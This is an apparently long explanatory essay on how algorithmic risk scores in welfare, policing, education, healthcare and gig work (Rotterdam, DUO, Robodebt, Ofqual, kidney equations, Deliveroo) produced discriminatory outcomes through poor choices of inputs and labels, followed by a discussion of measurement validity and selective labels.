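This argument is convincing about which inputs needed a justification, since a reader doesn't need statistics to ask what a woman's age at her first birth has to do with fraud. It is less convincing as a way to predict what a model will do. Van Schie and colleagues picked out 14 of the 315 inputs when they already knew which groups had scored high, which a reader in 2017 would not have known. Turkish speakers were under-represented in the top tenth in Lighthouse's tests, though such a reader might well have guessed that the language field would count against them. Few people would have guessed that a blank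 in a field such as "attitude" could raise a score. The importance figures would not have settled these questions, because they measure how heavily a model relies on an input, not whether that input raises or lowers the score.

Van Schie and colleagues add that numerical tests are often difficult before a system is in service, whereas anyone can study its categories. The contrast is weaker for Rotterdam than they suggest, because scoring the same people twice requires a trained model and some old records, and the city had both before it sent any letters. It could have read the list to identify suspect inputs and then tested those.

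The same letter shows how hard it is to remove personal characteristics from a list of variables afterwards. In 2021 the city dropped sex, several language variables and several health variables, but kept the number of children and the age at first childbirth. Age at first childbirth is based on the mother's age, so a model without a field for sex can still learn something about who is a woman. Rotterdam never used the revised model. By 2023 the city was choosing people for investigation at random, and in 2025 its administration proposed changes to its rules for algorithms, based partly on the auditors' advice (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2025).

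### Police in Durham and family benefits in France

Rotterdam collected its own inputs, but Durham Constabulary, a police force in north-east England, bought one of the inputs for its Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART). HART predicted how likely people in custody were to reoffend within two years, and those with a moderate risk could join a rehabilitation programme instead of facing prosecution. Most of its 34 inputs described a person's past offences, but the purchased one was a code from Mosaic, a set of consumer profiles that the credit company Experian sells to marketers. Mosaic sorts households into types with names such as "Disconnected Youth" and "Asian Heritage". HART used the code even though criminologists from Cambridge University had helped to develop the tool. The campaign group Big Brother Watch drew public attention to the profiles in 2018, and the force dropped them. Anyone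 who had asked for the category names before launch could have raised the same objection then.

In the early 2010s the French family benefits agency, CNAF, began scoring households to decide whose payments to check. The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net obtained the code of older versions and published it in 2023. A low income, unemployment and receipt of minimum income support all raised the score. The agency replies that the score looks for overpayments, and that people whose income changes often have more complicated claims and therefore more errors. If so, the poorest claimants undergo the most checks because the rules are hardest for them to follow. In October 2024 fifteen organisations, including La Quadrature du Net and Amnesty International France, asked the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, to end the scoring.

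### The Fraud Scorecard and the childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch Fraud Scorecard, or *fraudescorekaart*, was a spreadsheet with a short program attached, which made it easier to understand than a model with 500 trees. Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* describes how more than a hundred Dutch municipalities used it over two decades to score people on benefits. Its risk factors included working as a taxi driver, level of education and living in a "risk neighbourhood", a term based on somebody's opinion rather than statistics. Any municipal official could have opened the spreadsheet and asked where the points came from, but nobody outside ever validated the calculations.

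People with high scores could expect extra checks and unannounced home visits. Tamara, a young woman in the municipality of Horst aan de Maas, scored high in Lighthouse's reconstruction, partly because of her debts. She had frequent visits for as long as she received benefits, though the journalists could not confirm what score the municipality had given her. Officials phased out the scorecard nationally in 2020. Their internal emails show they were worried about how the scorecard would look after the childcare benefits scandal. Several municipalities kept using another product with the same calculation, and four agreed to stop only when reporters called.

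In the childcare scandal, the Dutch tax authorities wrongly accused more than 20,000 families of benefit fraud. Some families lost their homes, many were ruined financially, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. The authorities used a machine learning model, among other methods, to choose which parents to investigate. Its inputs included income and whether the applicant was a Dutch national, and Lighthouse notes that the Dutch Data Protection Authority criticised the model for using them. In its 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines*, Amnesty International described the use of nationality as racial profiling. Anyone reading the list of inputs would have seen nationality named there, without having to uncover a proxy for it.

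Sources disagree about how much of the harm came from the model. The WIRED article on Rotterdam says the false accusations resulted from the use of a machine learning system, while Lighthouse's own account says the extent of the model's role remains unclear. According to Van Schie and colleagues, the tax authorities also used a fraud register from 2013 to 2020, whose entries included notes on people's "non-western appearance" and their donations to mosques. Another policy was to reclaim a whole year's allowance when parents could not account for a small part of the costs. A risk model affects whose file an official opens, but that policy determined what happened to a family afterwards. If the model had not used nationality, the authorities would probably have investigated a different mix of families and treated them just as severely.

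Van Schie and colleagues list eight Dutch government systems with known problems of this kind. They describe officials removing an input based on personal characteristics before full use in only one case. The Dutch police tested a system for predicting where crimes would occur that used the percentage of residents with a "non-western migration background", but removed this input before the national launch in 2017. The system still learned from past crime reports, which reflect where the police had chosen to look.

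### Three inputs at the student grants agency

Dutch students who live away from home receive a larger grant, which gives some of them a reason to register at an address where they do not live. To find students who did this, the student finance agency, DUO, used a rule based only on type of education, age, and distance from the parents' address. Vocational students, younger students and those living near their parents got higher risk scores. DUO scored more than 350,000 students between 2012 and 2023, according to *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025). An employee then went down the list from the highest score and decided whom to visit, and an outside firm made the visits.

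The idea for these inputs seems to have come from DUO's investigators, as DutchNews.nl (2024) reports that DUO drew on their "experience". The inputs were public. Algorithm Audit's *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) ("preventing bias"), a study that DUO commissioned from a non-profit foundation, found them in letters to parliament and court judgments from 2012 onwards. It found no evidence that members of parliament, government auditors, journalists, lawyers or campaigners had warned DUO that the criteria might be biased. However, the education ministry (Ministerie van OCW, 2024) cites an inquiry by the accounting firm PwC, which concluded that the ministry and DUO had failed to act properly on earlier signals about unwanted effects.

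DUO examined the rule once, in 2019, after the scale of the childcare scandal became known. It checked whether the rule discriminated directly and correctly concluded that it did not, since the rule had no field for ethnic origin. Algorithm Audit found no sign that anyone considered indirect discrimination, in which a neutral-looking criterion puts one group at a disadvantage. The people who did the check had only three criteria to read, but they looked for a prohibited characteristic and did not ask who lives near their parents or attends a basic vocational course.

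DUO could not measure the effect itself because it held no data on students' origins. In May 2024 the national statistics office supplied figures for groups of students, without identifying anyone. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) used these figures to show that the rule rated students of non-European background as high risk 2.0 times as often as students of Dutch origin. Both the lowest levels of vocational education and a short distance to the parents' home correlated strongly with a non-European background.

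The employees who reviewed the scores made the imbalance worse. They selected students of non-European background for a home visit 6.2 times as often as students of Dutch origin. Algorithm Audit found no sign of prejudice in individual officials and could not establish the exact cause, but the written instructions for staff are a likely cause. Staff were told to look for students registered close to their parents, which the score had already taken into account, and to leave out student houses. In 2014, students registered at zero distance from their parents had scores 3.7 times the average and were 8.3 times as likely as average to receive a visit. The staff's review of the outputs therefore repeated the assumption built into the rule.

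Students of non-European background were also 3.0 times as likely to have a visit that found nothing wrong. It is not known whether they misused the grant more often than others. DUO had tested random samples of 387 students in 2014 and 293 in 2017 and found misuse in 3.6 and 3.8 per cent of cases, or roughly 14 and 11 students, which is far too few to compare groups by origin. The samples also gave no consistent support for using age or type of education as signs of risk, and supported using distance only for certain ranges.

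The broadcaster NOS and the investigative website Investico made the case public in June 2023 after questioning lawyers who had defended students against DUO. Of the lawyers' 376 cases, 367 involved a student with a migration background. Clients who hire a lawyer are not a fair sample of everyone DUO visited, but later official figures showed a similar pattern, as students of non-European background made up 79 to 85 per cent of those who lodged an objection. The minister stopped the selection process immediately and apologised in March 2024. Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* (2024) classes the profiling as discrimination by both race and socio-economic status.

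In October 2024 a Dutch court threw out DUO's evidence against one student because the agency had obtained it through a discriminatory selection. The ministry expected other courts to agree, so it decided to reverse every fine and repayment since 2012, for about 10,000 students. Students who really had cheated will also get their money back. The ministry regrets this but sees no way to separate them from the others, because the inspectors' visits were the only evidence.

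Ministerie van OCW (2026) later accepted that the state is liable for the damage. It is offering €2,000 plus interest to each student who had to pay, and €500 to each of about 12,000 students who had a visit but no penalty. It expects this to cost €80 million, about half of it for administration, and to take until 2030. The €80 million is in addition to the €61 million it had set aside to reverse the fines and repayments.

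DUO now selects students for checks at random. Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission* reports that a state commission on discrimination has advised the rest of government to give up data-driven profiling too, and either check people at random or check everyone. The commission also found that DUO had not sufficiently considered alternatives to its algorithm.

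Random selection finds misuse far less often than the old process did. In 2014 inspectors found misuse in 38.9 per cent of the cases the old process selected, against 3.6 per cent in the random sample. To find 39 students who misuse the grant, DUO would have needed about 100 visits under the old process and would need nearly 1,100 at random. Inspectors would then visit over a thousand innocent students, compared with about 60 before, though a student's background would no longer affect the odds of a visit. Nobody has shown how much of the old success rate depended on the inputs that caused the harm. DUO piloted risk-based selection between 2009 and 2012, and could have answered this question with a large random sample in those years, before it scored students nationwide.

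## Inputs that measured the wrong thing or left out what mattered

Rotterdam's list contained inputs that a reader could object to on sight, such as a woman's age at the birth of her first child. Other systems have harmed people through inputs that looked sensible, including medical bills, a year's wages and a school's exam results. Their designers misunderstood what a number measured, or never collected a fact needed for a fair decision.

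### Medical costs as a measure of illness

American hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complicated health problems dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to choose the patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million Americans a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital, with records on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015.

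The software used a year of each patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, to predict the patient's total medical costs for the following year. It did not use race. The hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme if their scores were in the top 3 per cent, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

The score predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 on average and white patients $4,995. But at the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

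Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same costs, because the health system spends less on Black patients who are just as ill. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average. All the patients had insurance, but poorer people may struggle to reach a clinic or take time off work, and Obermeyer and colleagues also cite evidence of discrimination by doctors and of patients' distrust. If a patient never saw a specialist, there was no specialist's bill, so the software correctly predicted a low cost, and the hospital took the low score as a sign of good health.

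To measure the effect, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They repeatedly replaced a white patient above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The swaps relied on patients' actual health in the year the score was meant to predict, which is information no model in use could have in advance. The higher figure therefore shows the size of the problem, and a hospital should not expect better software to reach it.

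They also trained three new models on the hospital's data. The models used the same inputs, again without race, and differed only in the label they were trained to predict. "Avoidable" costs are the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Label | Black patients in the top 3 per cent | Share of all costs found in that group | Share of all active chronic conditions found in that group |
|---|---|---|---|
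| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients. It also made the model worse at finding the most expensive patients, which matters to a hospital that runs the programme to save money. But that hospital may be mistaken about what the programme does, because the evidence the researchers cite suggests that such programmes do not reduce costs overall and mainly prevent sudden, serious deterioration.

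Doctors made the final decision on who joined, but they corrected little of the scores' racial bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. If the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3 per cent, and picking those among them with the worst predicted health would have raised it to 26.9 per cent.

The manufacturer could have caught the fault before selling the product. When the researchers contacted it, it repeated their analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Together they replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, and the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758. They planned to build on this in a later version of the product. Any hospital that held both scores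 and diagnoses could have made the same comparison. But the industry judged these products by how well they predicted costs, as the Society of Actuaries did when it evaluated ten of them, and that standard did not reveal the fault.

### A year's income divided into fortnights

From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government used an automated calculation, known as Robodebt, to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. By law, a person's entitlement depended on their actual income in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures from employers often covered a whole financial year. The system compared these figures with what people had declared and asked anyone whose figures differed to explain the difference online. If they did not reply, or simply confirmed the employer's figure, the system spread the income evenly over the period and treated the average as their actual income in each fortnight.

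Suppose a woman works from July to December, the first half of the Australian tax year, and earns $26,000. She then loses her job and claims a benefit of $500 a fortnight for the other half of the year, truthfully declaring no income. Suppose also that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100 a fortnight. (These benefit rules are simpler than the real ones.)

| | What happened | What the calculation assumed |
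|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight, July to December | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| Income per fortnight, January to June | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight, January to June | $500 | $50 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | $6,500 | $650 |
| Supposed debt | $0 | $5,850 |

The government also added a 10 per cent penalty to debts, which would bring the woman's bill to $6,435. Her employer's figure and everything she declared are correct. The error comes from dividing a year's income by 26 and applying the result to fortnights when she earned nothing.

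Something similar happened to Deanna Amato, who worked full time for the first half of a financial year and then claimed a student benefit. Her court case led the government to admit in 2019 that the method was unlawful. Uneven incomes like hers were common. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* describes an analysis of government data on people who had earnings and received benefits in the same year. Fewer than 3 per cent of those on youth payments, and about 5 per cent of those on Newstart, the main unemployment payment, had a stable income over the whole year. Averaging was therefore wrong for nearly everyone the government might apply it to. Before launch, the government could have checked how many recipients had stable incomes, because people had been declaring their earnings to it for years.

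Officials had used averaging before, but only in limited circumstances and often with the person's agreement. Each year they reviewed about 20,000 of the files with the largest discrepancies and asked employers for details when necessary. Robodebt extended the search to 866,857 discrepancies over three past years and removed most of the staff from the process. It also shifted the burden of proof to people who might have to find payslips from five years earlier, although the government's website told them to keep payslips for six months.

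The Department of Human Services, which administered benefits, designed the scheme, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for policy. LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* reports that in November 2014, before the launch, lawyers advised Social Services that averaging was inconsistent with the legislation. A policy adviser added that the debts might be wrong. In a February 2015 briefing, ministers were still told that the law would have to change. By early March, the proposal for Cabinet did not mention averaging and stated that no legislation was necessary, according to an overview by the royal commission that later investigated the scheme, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Ministers who read only that proposal could not have found the fault, because it did not describe the calculation.

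The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Mark Withnell, a senior official at Human Services, intentionally misled Social Services staff while they prepared the Cabinet proposal. It also found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, during a 2017 inquiry. The Ombudsman decided that year that the scheme complied with the law. The investigators cleared four other people of corrupt conduct. They did not refer anyone for prosecution because key admissions would not be admissible in a criminal court.

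The designers had other chances to notice these problems. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 per cent of people who received a letter made contact, so the government could have predicted that averaging would become the usual method rather than a last resort. It launched the online system nationally in September 2016 without properly evaluating the pilots or consulting outside groups that worked with welfare recipients. A welfare adviser would probably have known how many clients worked irregular hours or no longer lived at the address on file.

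Robodebt affected about 450,000 people, according to SBS's *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*. Some went without food, and two mothers in the class action had lost sons to suicide after the young men received debt notices. The government had expected the wider package of measures to save $1.7 billion over five years, but Robodebt has cost it more than $2.4 billion.

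The government refunded or cancelled the debts and paid about $112 million in a first settlement in 2022. Evidence from the royal commission then helped lawyers reopen the case, and in June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further $475 million in compensation. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027, while people who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028.

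The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that, at the design stage, departments write down the assumptions and inputs behind their proposals, attach any legal advice on whether the law must change, and consult advocacy groups before altering the benefits system. It also wanted the government to make business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. An expert could have found the fault in the rule "divide annual income by 26" by reading it, without training data or a computer.

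### Schools' past results and students' grades

In spring 2020 the British government cancelled school exams because of Covid-19, and Ofqual, the regulator in England, had to arrange grades without them. Teachers submitted a grade for each student in each subject and ranked the students by strength. Ofqual (2020) calculated that the teachers' generous grades, without an adjustment, would have made A-level results 12 percentage points better on average than in 2019, a larger rise than in any previous year.

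Ofqual used a statistical model to bring the grades down. For most schools, the model estimated how many students should get each grade in a subject, mainly from the school's past results, with an adjustment for how well that year's group had done in earlier exams. It then assigned those grades in the order of the teachers' ranking. Suppose a school enters 20 students for chemistry, and the model predicts two top grades and one fail. The first two students in the ranking get the top grade and the last one fails, even if the teacher expected all 20 to pass. The last student's earlier results affect the estimate for the whole group, but they do not raise that student's grade above a fail.

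Ofqual's *Draft Minutes* (2020) for 13 May record the board's decision to give a school's history more weight than its teachers' grades, where this would bring results closer to what students would probably have achieved in exams. The board also chose to ignore trends, so a school would get no credit for three years of improvement. Ofqual relied more on teachers for small groups, because the results of a few past students are a poor guide to how the next few will do. Students could not appeal against their teacher's grade or their place in the ranking.

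Ofqual's *Draft Minutes* (2020) for 3 June noted that effects on individual schools would be hard to measure before grades were awarded. In early July, Ofqual (2020) expected national results to be between 1 and 2 per cent higher than before, and said it had given students the benefit of the doubt in every relevant decision about the model. Students did benefit in the national total, but a total can look right even when thousands of individual grades are too high or too low. In August, about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and the EDPS reports that this disproportionately affected students from disadvantaged backgrounds.

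Statisticians had raised the relevant questions in the spring. The Royal Statistical Society's *RSS alerts Ofqual to the statistical issues relating to exam grading* (2020) contains its first email to the regulator, from 9 April. In a later letter, two of its officers, Ashby and Witherspoon, listed the points the society had raised: teachers' grades would probably be too high, their rankings would be unreliable for students in the middle, and some schools' results might vary too much from year to year to support a prediction. The society raised these points without access to Ofqual's data. It also accepted that Ofqual could not settle the details of a model before schools had sent in their grades.

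The Royal Statistical Society proposed two independent experts for Ofqual's advisory group, which it felt had too many current or former employees of the government and the exam regulators. Ofqual would consider them only if they signed a confidentiality agreement, and the two never joined. Ashby and Witherspoon understood the agreement to bar the experts from commenting on the chosen model for several years, and they say the society never got an official answer to its objections. Ofqual (2020) says the society received a reply on 3 July with assurances about the agreement's purpose. Research Live's *Ofqual hits back at RSS A-level criticisms* quotes Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, as saying that the agreement covered only confidential information shared within the group and left members free to comment on the model.

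According to the May minutes, the board left final decisions about the model to an Ofqual director, Michelle Meadows, "in discussion with" Mike Cresswell, who chaired the advisory group and also sat on the board. Cresswell therefore had a formal voice, though not a veto, and the group's other members could advise only through him or the staff. This slightly complicates the EDPS's account of an advisory group without power. Ofqual had consulted the public on its general approach, but its board decided to show the final details only to the exam boards, so outsiders could not examine the whole method until the results were about to reach students.

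After protests, Ofqual told the exam boards to reissue the grades. Noden, Rutherford and colleagues (2021), in *Grading gaps in summer 2020*, explain that the calculated grades lacked public confidence and that teachers' grades replaced them. This brought back the grade inflation the model was meant to prevent. According to figures put to the acting head of Ofqual at a UK parliamentary committee, the share of A-level entries with an A or A* rose by 12.9 percentage points overall and by 22.3 points in music. Students from other years who competed for the same jobs and university places had no such advantage.

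A better design might have been possible. In a statement on 6 August, the Royal Statistical Society (2020) pointed to statistical techniques that allow for uncertainty in rankings and wanted Ofqual to consider individual adjustments. But no calculation could have shown how a student would have done in an exam they never sat. Ofqual could have published several possible models in June, along with the number of students whose grades each would raise or lower, and let people debate them before anyone knew their own grade.

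### The race multiplier in kidney tests

To estimate how well a person's kidneys filter blood, doctors measure creatinine, a waste product that comes mainly from muscle. An equation converts the creatinine level, age and sex into an estimated filtration rate. For about two decades, most American laboratories also multiplied the result by a fixed number if the patient was Black.

The multiplier came from a 1999 study by Andrew Levey and colleagues, who compared creatinine with direct measurements of kidney function. Black participants had higher creatinine on average than white participants whose kidneys worked equally well. The researchers attributed this to greater muscle mass, on thin evidence, and added a multiplier of about 1.2. A revised equation in 2009 lowered it to 1.159 but still applied the same correction to every Black patient, whatever their build or ancestry.

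An adult in the United States can start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant once their estimated filtration rate falls to 20 or below, or once they begin dialysis. Suppose two patients of the same age and sex have identical blood tests, and the equation gives both a rate of 18 before the correction for race. The white patient's waiting time can start, but the Black patient's result is raised to 18 × 1.159 = 20.9, so that patient has to get sicker first. Waiting time strongly affects who receives a kidney, so the delay can mean extra years on dialysis.

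This input was already visible because many laboratory reports printed one result for African American patients and another for everyone else. Some doctors and medical students objected, and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston dropped the race multiplier in 2017. In 2021 a task force of the two main American kidney organisations recommended a new equation without race. The national transplant network banned race-based calculations in 2022, and from January 2023 it required hospitals to find Black patients whom the old equation had delayed and backdate their waiting time.

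The Associated Press reported that by mid-March 2024 hospitals had corrected the waiting times of more than 14,300 Black patients, adding an average of two years. One of them, Jazmin Evans, learned that she should have joined the list in 2015 instead of 2019. Backdating moves people up the list but cannot help those who died before the correction.

The multiplier reflected a real difference between the groups in the data, so removing it involved a trade-off. Lesley Inker and colleagues, who developed the new equation in 2021, found that the 2009 version overestimated Black participants' kidney function by a median of 3.7 units. Without the multiplier, that version would have underestimated it by 7.1. The new equation underestimates it by 3.6 and overestimates everyone else's by 3.9. An estimate that is too low can also do harm, for example if it leads a doctor to prescribe too small a dose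 of a drug. Adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, reduced the gap between the groups, which suggests that race had been a proxy for something a laboratory could measure.

### Why a rider was absent

Deliveroo, a food delivery company, used to have its riders in Italy book their shifts for the coming week on Mondays. Riders with the best statistics could book at 11 a.m., and others had to wait until 3 or 5 p.m., when many of the good shifts were gone. The statistics covered how often riders worked at busy times and how often they missed a booked shift or cancelled it with less than 24 hours' notice.

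Three unions took the company to court in Bologna. On 31 December 2020 the court ruled that the ranking discriminated indirectly because it treated all late cancellations alike. A rider who joined a strike, fell ill or had to look after a child dropped in the ranking just like one who simply did not want to work. The company calculated the ranking correctly, but it recorded only that a rider was absent and not why, much as the invented benefits office counted a missed appointment without asking about the hospital.

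Deliveroo objected that the unions had not shown that any particular rider had lost work. The court considered it enough that the system could put people at a disadvantage for legally protected reasons. It also noted that the company already made exceptions for riders who had an accident on a shift or could not log in because of a technical fault. Deliveroo could evidently consider riders' reasons when it chose to. The court ordered the company to pay the unions €50,000 and publicise the ruling. Deliveroo had stopped using the booking system in November 2020, before the ruling.

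Any rider who had missed a shift through illness could have pointed out the fault before launch. Fixing it is harder, because a company that records the reasons for absences has to store information about its workers' health and strikes, and decide whether to believe what they say. It could instead ignore absences and accept that some riders will book shifts and not show up.

### Which faults a feature list reveals

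A person who had read only the list of features would have noticed some of these faults and missed others.

| Fault | Example | What the list reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | Medical costs stood in for illness | Nothing, because the label is not a feature |
| Wrong time period | Annual income determined fortnightly benefits | A possible mismatch, but not the division by 26 |
| Group history applied to individuals | A school's past results limited its students' grades | The use of past results, but not how much they count |
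| Unrevised correction | A multiplier raised Black patients' kidney results | The use of race, but not the size or age of the correction |
| Missing fact | A ranking ignored why riders were absent | Nothing directly, though a reader who knows the job may notice the gap |

In the case of the care programme, the list of inputs could even have misled a reader. It included past medical costs, which a reader worried about unequal access to doctors might have wanted to remove. But the researchers' model for chronic conditions selected far more Black patients with the same inputs, because it had a different label. Anyone who read only Rotterdam's 315 inputs would also have missed that its label counted honest mistakes as fraud.

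To spot the fault in Robodebt's income input, a reader would have needed to know that the law assessed people by the fortnight. "Annual income from employer" accurately describes an ordinary input, which is a problem only because of the rule it is used to apply. School history and race are easier to spot because a reader is likely to object on seeing the names. To judge how much harm they do, a reader would also need the formula and some test cases, such as a strong student at a school with weak past results.

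Reviewers who check only the inputs a system uses can miss relevant facts that nobody collected. A data scientist who checked every feature in Deliveroo's ranking might have found each one accurate and relevant to whether a rider would turn up. A rider would be more likely to ask whether the system recorded that she had been ill.

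## Deciding what to predict and which inputs to allow

A benefits office can examine its label (the outcome the model will predict) and inputs before anyone trains a model. It needs the benefit rules, the old records and somebody who knows how staff created them. It should examine the label first, because no choice of inputs can correct a model that predicts the wrong thing. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, recommend that organisations discuss their goals, criteria for success and possible risks before they look at any data. Teams with plenty of data are tempted to start by training models on whatever outcomes the files contain, and to continue if one is accurate enough.

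### What the label measures

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) borrow a distinction from the social sciences between a construct and its measurement. A construct is something people care about but cannot observe directly, such as how effective a teacher is or how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. An organisation has to make assumptions to infer the construct from things it can record. COMPAS, for instance, defines reoffending as "a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years". This definition counts people the police arrest by mistake and misses crimes that do not lead to an arrest.

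*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) compares what eight systems are supposed to predict with the outcomes their developers use. Four of the systems appear below, along with people whose decisions affect what gets recorded.

| System | Supposed to predict | Recorded outcome | Who affects the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Risk before trial | A new arrest within two years, or failure to appear in court | Police officers who choose where to patrol and whom to arrest |
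| Allegheny County's child protection score | Child maltreatment | Foster care or several referrals within two years | People who report families, and officials who remove children |
| Upstart, a lending model | Creditworthiness | Repayment or future salary | Lenders who set the terms, and employers who set pay |
| Facebook's suicide prediction | Risk of suicide | An assessment that someone was at high risk | Whoever made the assessment |

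If the people in the last column treat two groups differently, the label will differ between the groups even when their conduct does not.

A measurement is reliable if it gives similar results when repeated, as long as the thing measured hasn't changed. Many American school districts score teachers by changes in their pupils' test results. Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is very unlikely to have improved that much, so the score was probably measuring something else. The benefits office could test its label by giving a second investigator 50 closed files without the original findings and counting how often the two investigators agree.

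A label can be reliable without measuring the right thing, so Jacobs and Wallach also ask whether a measurement is valid. Among other things, a valid measurement covers the important aspects of the construct, agrees with other sound measures and does not pick up something unrelated. The office's label, "investigation found an error", is a poor measure of fraud because it includes honest mistakes. It may also reflect differences between investigators. If one finds errors in 30 per cent of files and a colleague finds them in 10 per cent of similar files, the label depends partly on who investigated. Agreement between two scores proves little if both have the same weakness. Jacobs and Wallach make this point about crime scores that all rely on arrests.

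The same checks apply if a language model produces the label, for example by reading old case notes and marking claimants as cooperative or not. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) uses Jacobs and Wallach's framework to examine the use of language models as judges.

An organisation with several possible labels can compare them in advance. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) does this by measuring how readily a model can learn from each group's data. Among patients at high predicted risk, the measure differed significantly between Black and white patients when the label was medical costs, but not when it was the number of active chronic conditions. Such a test can rank only the labels an organisation has already recorded.

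A label can be more or less valid, so somebody has to decide whether it is good enough for a particular use. A label such as "investigation found an error" may be adequate for choosing who gets a reminder to check their paperwork but inadequate for choosing whose home to visit.

### People missing from the records

In the benefits office's archive, 30 per cent of the 200 movers had an error, against 10 per cent of the 800 other people. Suppose the office picked the 800 at random, but opened a mover's file only when a caseworker noticed documents that did not match. If a random check of all movers would have found errors in only 10 per cent of their claims, moving would have no connection with errors. The model would still give moving a weight of 1.35, because the archive does not record the mismatched documents that prompted the investigations. It would raise the scores of all movers, including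 those whose documents matched.

Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels. It is harder to solve when the person who selected the cases knew things that are missing from the data, such as something a judge noticed in court. According to *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), analysts may then be able to estimate only a range. To get a single figure, they have to assume that the recorded facts account for who was selected and that everyone had some chance of being selected. The benefits office's archive doesn't meet the first assumption, and no statistical test on the archive alone would reveal this.

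Wang and colleagues give similar examples from systems in use. Upstart has repayment data only for people who received loans. Allegheny County's score draws on records of public services, which contain less about families who pay for therapy privately. A hospital model rated patients with asthma as having a low risk of readmission because doctors had often sent them to intensive care, where better treatment reduced the risk. If the hospital had used that prediction to decide who needed less care, it would have taken away the treatment that lowered their risk.

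An organisation can also make the problem worse after launch by training each new model on the cases that the last one selected. Insurers usually investigate only the claims with the highest predicted chance of fraud. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) found in simulations that this practice can prevent a model from ever learning the true probabilities of fraud, however many claims the insurer investigates. A method with some randomness in the selection did learn them.

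Random checks mostly reach innocent people, and small samples give imprecise estimates. If 10 per cent of movers have an error, 200 random checks would find about 20, but chance could easily produce anything from 12 to 28. The office would have to decide whether a trustworthy label is worth several hundred extra investigations.

### The case against predictive decisions

Wang and colleagues doubt that most organisations should go any further. They use the term predictive optimization for systems in which machine learning predicts something about a person's future and an organisation bases a decision on the prediction. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 examples, chose eight with serious consequences, and looked for seven flaws in each. The flaws include unsuitable labels, unrepresentative data, error rates that differ between groups, decisions that people cannot effectively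 contest, and incentives to game the system.

Predictive tools can also be inaccurate. COMPAS had access to 137 features, yet a simple model with two features predicted nearly as well. Epic, an American healthcare technology company, claimed that its tool for predicting sepsis would rank a patient who developed the condition above one who did not at least 76 per cent of the time. An independent study found that it did so 63 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

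Even an accurate prediction may not show what to do. Wang and colleagues found no social problem as simple as the example that defenders of prediction use, deciding whether to take an umbrella. That decision needs only a weather forecast, since carrying an umbrella does not affect the rain and plainly helps if it falls. A university may correctly predict that a student will drop out, but tutoring will not help if she is leaving to move to another city. Liu and colleagues describe an American programme that required unemployed people to attend training if a model predicted they would stay on benefits for a long time. A study of the programme found that people's predicted time on benefits was generally unrelated to how much they gained from it.

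Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems are "presumptively illegitimate", so developers should have to justify them before use. They provide 27 questions for developers to answer and suggest alternatives, such as a lottery among applicants who meet a minimum standard, or priority for broad categories of people. In the abstract of the 2024 version, they instead describe the approach as failing "on its own terms", which puts more weight on whether the systems achieve the accuracy, fairness and efficiency their developers promise.

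One reply is that the alternatives have faults too. *When is Automated Decision Making Legitimate?* discusses work by Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang, who found that American housing authorities gave veterans priority over households heavily burdened by rent, and rarely explained why. To build a model, the authorities would at least have had to state what they wanted to achieve. Wang and colleagues answer that officials could also test ordinary rules, and that simple formulas are often as accurate as machine learning.

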